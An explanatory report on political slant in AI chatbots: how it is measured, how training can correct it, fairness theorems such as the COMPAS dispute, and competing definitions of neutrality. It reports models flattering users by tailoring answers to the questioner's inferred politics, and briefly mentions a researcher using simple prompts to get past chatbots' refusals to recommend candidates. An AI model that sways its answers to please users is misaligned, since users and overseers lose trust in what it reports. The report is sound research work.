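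Further training on preference feedback changes the model itself, but the feedback may have to be lopsided to correct a slant. Liu and colleagues used a common method that trains models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Slanted models stayed close to where they had started when the training data had equal numbers of Democratic and Republican preferences. Strongly slanted models needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become balanced. No mixture restored the balance in some training sequences that included reinforcement learning.

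Training the model on a second round of example answers worked much better. Whatever the model's starting slant, a mixture with between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers made it agree equally with both parties. The mixture had no consistent effect on performance in general tests, so the correction needn't make a model less capable. But this kind of training also exaggerates uneven mixtures, so a developer who gets the balance slightly wrong can create a new slant. Someone also has to find the disputed questions and prepare answers from each side, because balancing Democratic and Republican answers doesn't correct a slant on a dispute between Armenians and Azerbaijanis.

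Changing the pretraining text is the most expensive option, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch and then repeat the post-training. It could remove leanings that nobody thought to test for, which corrective examples would probably miss. But if the developer then reused its old example answers, they could bring back much of the slant.

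## Which way do current AI systems lean, and how well can it be measured?

A company that wants to correct a political slant must first find out which way its model leans and how far. Researchers have given models political quizzes, asked members of the public to rate the models' answers, counted the arguments they offer for each side, and made them choose between candidates. In the United States, these tests have mostly found a lean to the left. The results differ on which models lean furthest, and in October 2026 one test found that Grok leaned strongly to the right.

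### Political quizzes

The most widely used quiz is the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 statements. It is easy to run, and every model gets the same questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave it to six models from five companies. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the models scored between −1.23 and −0.42. A habit of agreeing can't explain these left-leaning scores. By the researchers' count, the quiz has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

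Törnberg and Schimmel compared models with actual voters, which a Political Compass score doesn't do. They used 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys that had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered, and measured how far each model's answer was from each party's. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks "strongly support". If Democrats split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across the options, their answers are on average one step away from the model's. If Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, their answers are on average two steps away, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

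The six models were closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, they were closer to the Democrats 75 to 82 percent of the time. These percentages don't measure how much closer the models were.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that a single run of the Political Compass quiz was an unreliable guide to a model's position. The same model could score differently in different languages, and only an average over many runs and settings was stable.

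Hardly anyone gives a chatbot a multiple-choice quiz. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a model may tell real users it has no opinions, but a quiz makes it pick an option, which the researcher records as its preference. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore supplements multiple-choice questions, which give comparable numbers, with open-ended ones, which are closer to normal use.

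A model's quiz score may also be a poor guide to how it handles other political work. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, a mistake one would not expect from a left-wing reader. They also recognised 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content, which is a reason for caution about using models to judge slant.

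### Asking readers

Hall worked with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford to ask 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements in total, about 18 per person.

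Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. This agreement matters because Republicans' own distance from the centre might have explained a lean that only they noticed, but Democrats had no such reason to call an answer left-wing. However, Democrats saw a lean in only three of the five major models.

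Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times that of Google's, the least slanted. They rated models from Musk's company xAI as the second most slanted, although Musk advertises Grok as unbiased. The average lean of Google's and DeepSeek's models was too small to distinguish from neutral.

The researchers also tried telling the models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that US states remain divided. Respondents saw less slant in the neutral answers and rated them higher in quality. Republicans noticed the biggest change and became modestly more interested in using the models. All groups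 rated unslanted answers highest, and Hall told Schaul that people preferred them even to answers that matched their own party's views.

However, the instruction seems to work partly by adding words such as "balance" and "complex" to the answers. Readers may have rewarded a cautious tone as well as a fair choice of arguments, and their ratings don't distinguish the two. Ratings also don't measure accuracy. Hall acknowledges that readers may see a correct answer as slanted, though this matters less here because most of the questions were about values. He also says that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly, which is a serious drawback when companies replace their models every few months.

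### Counting arguments

In June 2026, The Washington Post put the study's questions to newer models. A reporter, instead of the study's 10,000 raters, marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model in the test, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Its answers endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder.

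Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. It did so even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, and it's doubtful that Gemini's answer was the best one.

Two models with a conservative image also leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning ones more often. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as its rivals, or even on their output. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles". Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers, 12 times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. That ratio is imprecise because the test had at most a few dozen questions, so only one or two answers could have been purely right-leaning.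 Still, someone who chose Arya for its conservative politics would often have got left-leaning answers.

Counting has the advantage that anyone can read an answer and check the reporter's label. The Post also asked every question five times and used an OpenAI model to label the repeated answers. Its labels matched the reporter's 98 percent of the time, and the shares of left and right arguments stayed fairly stable across the repeats.

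But this kind of count treats a passing mention of the other side the same as a full argument. The 30-word limit, which Anthropic criticised, may also have made answers more one-sided, though Gemini still gave both sides. OpenAI and Google couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

### Forcing a choice

Just before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. Both models could search the web and were told to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

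Those percentages leave out refusals. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, for 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times, according to Convovo's data as reported by 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. With refusals included in the total, GPT picked a Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok picked a Republican 66 percent of the time.

Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply picking likely winners. Their research also differed. Grok's search results included posts on X in 41 percent of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up health care and abortion, and sometimes searched only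 for the Democrat. Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes and crime.

Parikh then ran a trial of 30 races with web search off. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok picked three Democrats and refused 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in the model itself and that Grok's comes from its searches. A later run on all 479 races fits this conclusion, since Grok refused every time in 441 races and GPT in only 43. But these runs also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so they changed two things at once. In the main test, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't read. Hidden instructions may have affected what Grok searched for or whom it picked.

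OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface and a prompt that required a recommendation, and said that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. OpenAI has a point. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that when 160 Americans asked election questions from their own accounts, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about voting. Chatbots also mostly avoided naming a party before Spain's general election, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

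However, Parikh later used simple prompts to get past the refusals in both consumer apps, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. A forced choice can reveal a lean that refusals normally hide, but it can't show how often that lean affects the answers voters actually read, for instance when they ask which issues matter most in a race.

### How answers change with the person asking

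Most tests don't tell the model who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models still respond as if they were talking to a particular kind of person. They took the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and added a short introduction, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," without changing the questions or answer options. In a separate test with 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

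| Stated identity of the person asking | Share of 500 questions on which the models were closer to Democrats | Share of replies saying that the person wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The Republican introduction reversed the lean of all six models, while the Democratic one moved them only a little further left. An introduction from a university researcher studying AI made almost no difference. That fits with another result. When Törnberg and Schimmel left out the introduction and asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The two researchers conclude that quizzes partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined questioner who wants left-leaning answers.

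However, a model could treat the introduction "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift but doubt it explains all of it, because even without an introduction, the models predicted that a Democratic answer would be welcome.

They also note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right after the Republican introduction, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with a fixed ideology would have resisted the shift. This evidence is weak because, with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from just below zero to 0.98. Also, if every model ended up giving typical Republican answers, those that started further left would have moved further whatever caused the shift.

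Another of their checks suggests that pleasing researchers explains only a small part of the lean. They tried introducing the user as a student doing civics homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The student introduction produced practically the same answers as no introduction. The other two moved answers slightly to the right, but only about 7 percent as far as introducing the user as a conservative Republican did. If models leaned left mainly because they tailor answers to academics, the retiree introduction should have moved the answers much further.

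So the left lean in quiz answers seems to be what many ordinary users would get too, unless they reveal that they are conservative. Users may reveal this indirectly over many conversations, and a test that starts a new session for each question will miss any effect this has.

### What an average can hide

A model can also look moderate because strong leanings in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two models are scored on four issues, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). One scores 0 on every issue, while the other scores −0.9 on two and 0.9 on two. Both average zero, but the second gives a strongly partisan answer on every issue.

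*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern. The study began with 31 models and now covers 43. The researchers had the models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide Supreme Court cases as justices, and answer 46 survey questions as voters. Because real politicians, judges and voters had already faced the same choices, the researchers could place people and models on a common scale, where those who usually vote alike are close together.

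Many models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be further left than committed Democrats on one subject and further right than committed Republicans on another. Most models were about as inconsistent as the median American voter. Role-playing a politician might lead a model to produce a caricature, so Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the tests without the roles and got broadly similar results.

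This doesn't contradict the general lean to the left, because a model's answers can lean strongly left on some issues and strongly right on others, and still lean left on average. Other studies also find large differences between issues. In the Westwood study, readers saw a left lean in one widely used model on 24 of the 30 topics, but not on the other six. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that the default answers of every model except Grok leaned liberal on average, but that most models leaned conservative on a few issues. A company's single overall score could therefore hide the answers that users would complain about.

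### Elections outside the United States

Researchers in other countries have found a left lean in some tests but not in others. The Danish results partly match the American ones. In a quiz written for Danish candidates, all the models came out at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. The team then asked models to recommend parties to fictitious voters whose views came from real candidates' answers. The models recommended three parties too often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives or Venstre, both centre-right parties. This mixture could not have been predicted from the models' own quiz positions.

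In Germany, one model's voting advice was skewed in a different direction. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula for matching voters to parties, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. For most respondents, following the advice would still have improved the match between their views and their party's.

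Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports no clear preference for any party. The paper itself, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), adds that the texts tended towards the position of the Social Democrats. Only Grok was as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party, as to the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats are both left of centre and Sweden's largest party, so the models may have been leaning left or reproducing the most common position. GPT wrote the most balanced texts, although American readers had seen OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

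Japan is the clearest exception to a general left lean. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters during the 2026 election. When the question didn't mention the voter's policy views, three of the models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 percent of their answers. More than half the time, the other two refused to recommend any party.

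The advice changed when the voter took a position. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points. Two other parties hold equally left-wing views on that issue, so the voter's opinion alone can't explain the choice. Four more powerful models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

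Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models could find online. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI crawlers, while Japan's major newspapers block them, and the models often mistook party newspapers for independent journalism. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by removing the party's site from the search results. Also, Grok, which showed the largest shifts towards the Communists, cited national newspapers more than party sites.

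### What survives the criticisms

The best-supported finding is that most major models lean left by default on American political questions. Each way of measuring the lean has a possible weakness. Quiz answers might be fitted to what a researcher would seem to expect, readers might mistake tone for balance, and a short word limit might cause a model to leave out the second side. Because these weaknesses differ, it would be a coincidence if they had all produced the same lean. The evidence is strongest for models from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

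Rankings of individual models are much less dependable. American readers in 2025 rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral, but its newer model gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its answers to the Post. Grok's developer ranked as the second most left-leaning in 2025, but in October 2026 Grok recommended Republicans almost every time it chose a major-party candidate. Some of these differences come from new versions and some from new methods, and nobody has run all the methods on the same versions to measure how much each contributes.

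Someone who wants to choose a chatbot by its politics would need test results for the current app, in their own language and on the issues they care about. The testers should ask ordinary questions, repeat them from accounts with different histories, and count refusals separately. No single test described here does all of that.

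## Can any system be neutral?

Measuring a system's slant requires a neutral point for comparison, and researchers disagree about where that point is and whether it exists. They have proved that software that scores people usually can't meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once. No such proof covers answers to political questions, but definitions of neutrality conflict there too, so a developer has to choose one.

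### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program from Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with what the defendants did next. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

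| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a score of 5 or more, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a score of 4 or less, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those with a score of 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. Northpointe answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the product, but that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal would see it very differently.

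Both sides had their numbers roughly right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also affected the figures on how reliable a high score was, but barely changed the error rates the reporters had criticized.

### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's standard and the reporters' standard can't both hold when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her argument uses four quantities, which anyone can calculate separately for each group:

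- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Correct and wrong flags occur in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so multiplying the correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

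FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 20 percent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.2). If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the program flags 400 of them. It also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of 20 percent. If 200 people in the second group reoffend, the program flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 5 percent. Although PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending.

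Making the false positive rates match would require giving up something else. To lower the higher rate to 5 percent without making flags less reliable, the program would have to miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders. To raise the lower rate to 20 percent, it would have to flag another 120 harmless people in the other group, and only half of that group's flags would then be correct.

The same equation explains much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had been as reliable for each group as it was for all defendants together, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. The difference in base rates alone would have produced about three quarters of the gap in the table. However, the base rates count arrests. If the police were quicker to arrest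 Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates came from policing, and the equation would not show it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 in each group reoffend. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't reoffend.

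A calculation shows why the three conflict. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is never wrong. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This applies to a human judge who estimates risks as well as to a program.

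Another common standard, demographic parity, requires flagging the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites work by Barocas and colleagues showing that any two of demographic parity, calibration and equal error rates conflict with each other. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside because it is hard to justify for predicting crime, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

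### What the theorems leave open

Under these theorems, some systems can still be less unfair than others. In the example with two groups, if a better program raised PPV to 0.95 and cut FNR to 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5 percent and about 1 percent. The gap between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Both groups would be better off, though their rates would still differ.

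Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn this into a general rule for scores that are calibrated across the whole population. They define a score's "unfairness budget" as a weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups. The budget equals the score's average squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups behave, which is one group's share of reoffenders minus its share of everyone else. Halving the error therefore halves the budget. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only convert one kind of unfairness into another. But the total can hide unfairness, because amounts in opposite directions cancel out.

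Small violations may also be tolerable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting several conflicting standards at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Both findings can be true. Someone who accepts a gap of a few percentage points can choose from many more models than someone who insists on a tiny one, and deciding how big a gap to accept is a moral judgement.

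Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice of fairness standard depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score can keep someone in jail, the most obvious harm is to defendants wrongly rated high-risk. In the hospital programme, a high score brought extra nursing, so the patients who lost out were the sick people the software missed.

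### Competing definitions for political answers

The theorems don't carry over directly to chatbots, because they rely on a record of outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffended within two years. There is no such record for political opinions, such as whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. But people who want a neutral answer to that question can still mean quite different things by "neutral."

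The simplest policy is for a chatbot to refuse political questions, so that it visibly takes no side and says nothing slanted. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that refusing may frustrate users and can keep them from learning their rights. A model that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's is also biased, even if none of its answers are. Changing the subject can also influence users. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that schools currently get 30 percent, the user may take that figure as a recommendation.

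A chatbot could also try to be neutral by matching public opinion. If 60 percent of the public wanted a $15 minimum wage, the chatbot would support it in 60 percent of its answers, or give supporters 60 percent of the space. Researchers often compare models with opinion polls, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that nobody in that literature argues that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. A chatbot that followed the polls would give a minority's arguments less room just because fewer people held them, and it would change its answers whenever opinion shifted.

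A chatbot could instead present every major view. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls's view that free societies will always contain reasonable people with conflicting beliefs. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer still has to decide which views qualify. Each added view also makes the answer longer, and the weakest view may gain credibility from appearing beside the others. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which covering more viewpoints tended to go with lower scores for political neutrality. The correlation was only moderate, but it suggests that improving one of these qualities may not improve the other.

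Anthropic's test of paired requests uses a different definition, equal treatment of opposing requests. Fisher and colleagues have a broader version, uniform neutrality, in which the system also treats users alike regardless of who they are or where they live. They admit that such a system could still give biased answers. For example, a chatbot that praised both Donald Trump and Barack Obama would be consistent, but neither answer would be balanced. Someone also has to decide which requests count as opposing, which is easy for two essays on the minimum wage but much harder for two presidents with different records.

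Stray's standard of equal approval lets people on each side judge whether a system is neutral. His essay for the Center for Human-Compatible AI borrows the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute will accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they still disagree with each other.

The same answer can be neutral under one of these definitions and biased under another. A chatbot that writes a one-sided essay against the minimum wage on request may have treated mirrored requests equally, but it has not presented every major view. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, deals with this by judging each answer together with its question. Its panel of experts drew up a flowchart that first sorts the question by type. If the user asks for one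 side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the chatbot should correct it without going too far the other way. If the user asks what the government should do, the answer has to be balanced.

When two other experts applied these rules to about 160 answers, their agreement score was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less, at 0.65, on which way the slanted answers leaned. So trained people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but that doesn't show the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the only or best one. They say a passing answer is "approximately" neutral and acknowledge that a different panel might have set a different standard.

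### Is true neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can build a truly neutral AI system. They argue partly from philosophy that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who insists on it already prefers some values to others. The political spectrum has no neutral point either, because a moderate position is still a position. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, either, because its effects are too uncertain to predict and its makers' true intentions are hidden.

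The remaining arguments that no system can be neutral are technical. Models learn from biased text and biased raters. Their output is also partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average would give some people slanted answers.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The fact that moderation is a position doesn't show that every answer takes one, because a chatbot can describe two positions without adopting the compromise between them. The point about silence concerns its effects. A library that lends books to everyone may help the better-organised party more, but most people would still distinguish it from one that removed the other party's books. Fisher and colleagues allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which a policy doesn't assume that any one idea of the good life is superior, provided people accept that this too depends on values such as tolerance.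 Their argument works well against the idea of a system that is free of all values or has no effect on politics, but it doesn't rule out one that treats the two sides of a particular dispute fairly.

They don't want developers to give up, either. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

- In a single answer, a system can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias.
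- Across all its answers, a system can treat everyone alike, reflect each user's own views, or come with a public account of its biases. They suggest a "political nutrition label" for this.
- Across the whole market, many systems with different biases can make up for one another. This is close to LeCun's proposal.

Calling all of these approximations is a little misleading because they approximate different things. A system that reflects each user's views can't also treat everyone the same, so a developer can get closer to one ideal only by moving away from the other. A company's promise to be "more neutral" therefore means very little unless the company says which definition it is using.

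Fisher and colleagues also tested how four models, all since replaced, handled different kinds of question. They wanted straight answers to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several perspectives 69 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side in 21 percent of its answers about rights and 8 percent of its answers about political opinions. These figures are rough, because another model labelled the answers, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with its labels about 75 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the desired response for each kind of question, and someone who thinks the scope of human rights is debatable could prefer Claude's answers.

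### Testing equal approval

Stray and his colleagues have since turned equal approval into a formal definition and tested it on a large number of Americans. They average each side's approval of an answer to a disputed question. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. They define the neutral answer as the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval is closest to equal, and call this maximum equal approval.

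Suppose a chatbot has four possible answers about the minimum wage, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.46 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

Declining to answer gets equal approval from both sides, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer every other answer. Of the other three answers, the one that gives both sides' cases has the smallest gap in approval, so it is the neutral one even though its scores aren't exactly equal.

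*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* covers 20 issues that divide Americans mainly by their values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The researchers took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, nearly all lightly edited real posts, ranging from calm to hostile. In one, the writer asks people who wanted to ban trans women from the Olympics where all the predicted gold medals are. Five models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered every question in their default style. For each question, GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph for each side between an opening and a closing that took no position. This produced 1,600 answers, none longer than about 150 words.

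The researchers recruited 7,434 people. Each stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it, and rated seven statements about the answer and the AI that wrote it. This produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use only the statement "I approve of this AI response", which leaves 29,736 ratings, or about 19 per answer. The averages across all 20 issues are therefore much more reliable than the results for any single issue.

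Approval runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for people who neither agree nor disagree. A score of 0.68 means that the average reader was somewhat closer to "agree" than to the middle, not that 68 percent of people approved.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
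| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On all 20 issues, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best kind reached 0.70 with both. The researchers call this high approval. That is fair only by comparison, because even answers that argued entirely for the reader's own side averaged about 0.75.

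The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to equal approval on 12 of them. People gave it about 8 percent less approval than an answer that took their side, but rated it at most 2 percent lower on fairness. Stray's earlier essay had proposed asking people only whether an answer fairly included their view, so asking whether they approved of it was probably a harder test.

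Balanced answers lost much more approval on a few issues. On abortion, conservatives gave the balanced answer 26 percent less approval than the one-sided answer, and on moving money from the police to social services, liberals gave it 14 percent less. The researchers think these readers objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin", and no balanced answer will seem neutral to someone who feels that way.

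GPT leaned furthest of the models that leaned liberal by default. Asking it for balance raised its score with conservatives by 0.08 and lowered its score with liberals by only 0.03. Much of GPT's lean on these questions therefore came from its default way of answering, which a developer could change fairly easily.

Grok's default answers were almost perfectly even on average, but they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion and universal basic income, and conservative on others, such as deportation and taxes on the wealthy. Both sides liked them less than GPT's balanced answers, and they were on the frontier for only one issue.

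Participants approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to calm ones, especially when the models answered in their default manner. This matters because real users often ask loaded questions. But the participants were rating answers to other people's questions, and some may have disliked an answer because the question annoyed them. The person who posted the question about gold medals might have judged the answer differently.

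### Objections to equal approval

One objection is that people can approve of a false answer. The researchers reply that they chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They also think facts and values are hard to separate in most real controversies, because people disagree about which sources to trust. They expect equal approval from both sides to favour accurate answers, since readers on each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other.

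That last reply depends on readers noticing the error. An opponent of the minimum wage may well spot a false claim about job losses in an argument for raising it, but a false claim that both sides believe would not count against the answer. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the researchers leave the question of whether their method promotes true beliefs to future work. In response to the worry that repeating bad ideas spreads them, they say that an idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that people who feel shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for extreme cases such as incitement to violence.

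The study also sorted everyone into two sides. It grouped people who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases with those who wanted it legal in most, though the two groups might want very different answers. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the definition works with more than two sides. They sensibly let the sides vary by issue, because most participants took the liberal position on some issues and the conservative one on others. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had particularly little to do with a person's general politics.

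They suggest that software could in future find the sides by grouping people with similar opinions. The method they propose guarantees representation to any like-minded group that is large enough, which means 250 people when there are four sides and 1,000 people in total. Stray's essay suggests that testers could handle perhaps three to five sides in practice. It also warns that someone could manipulate the system by making a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in the training data.

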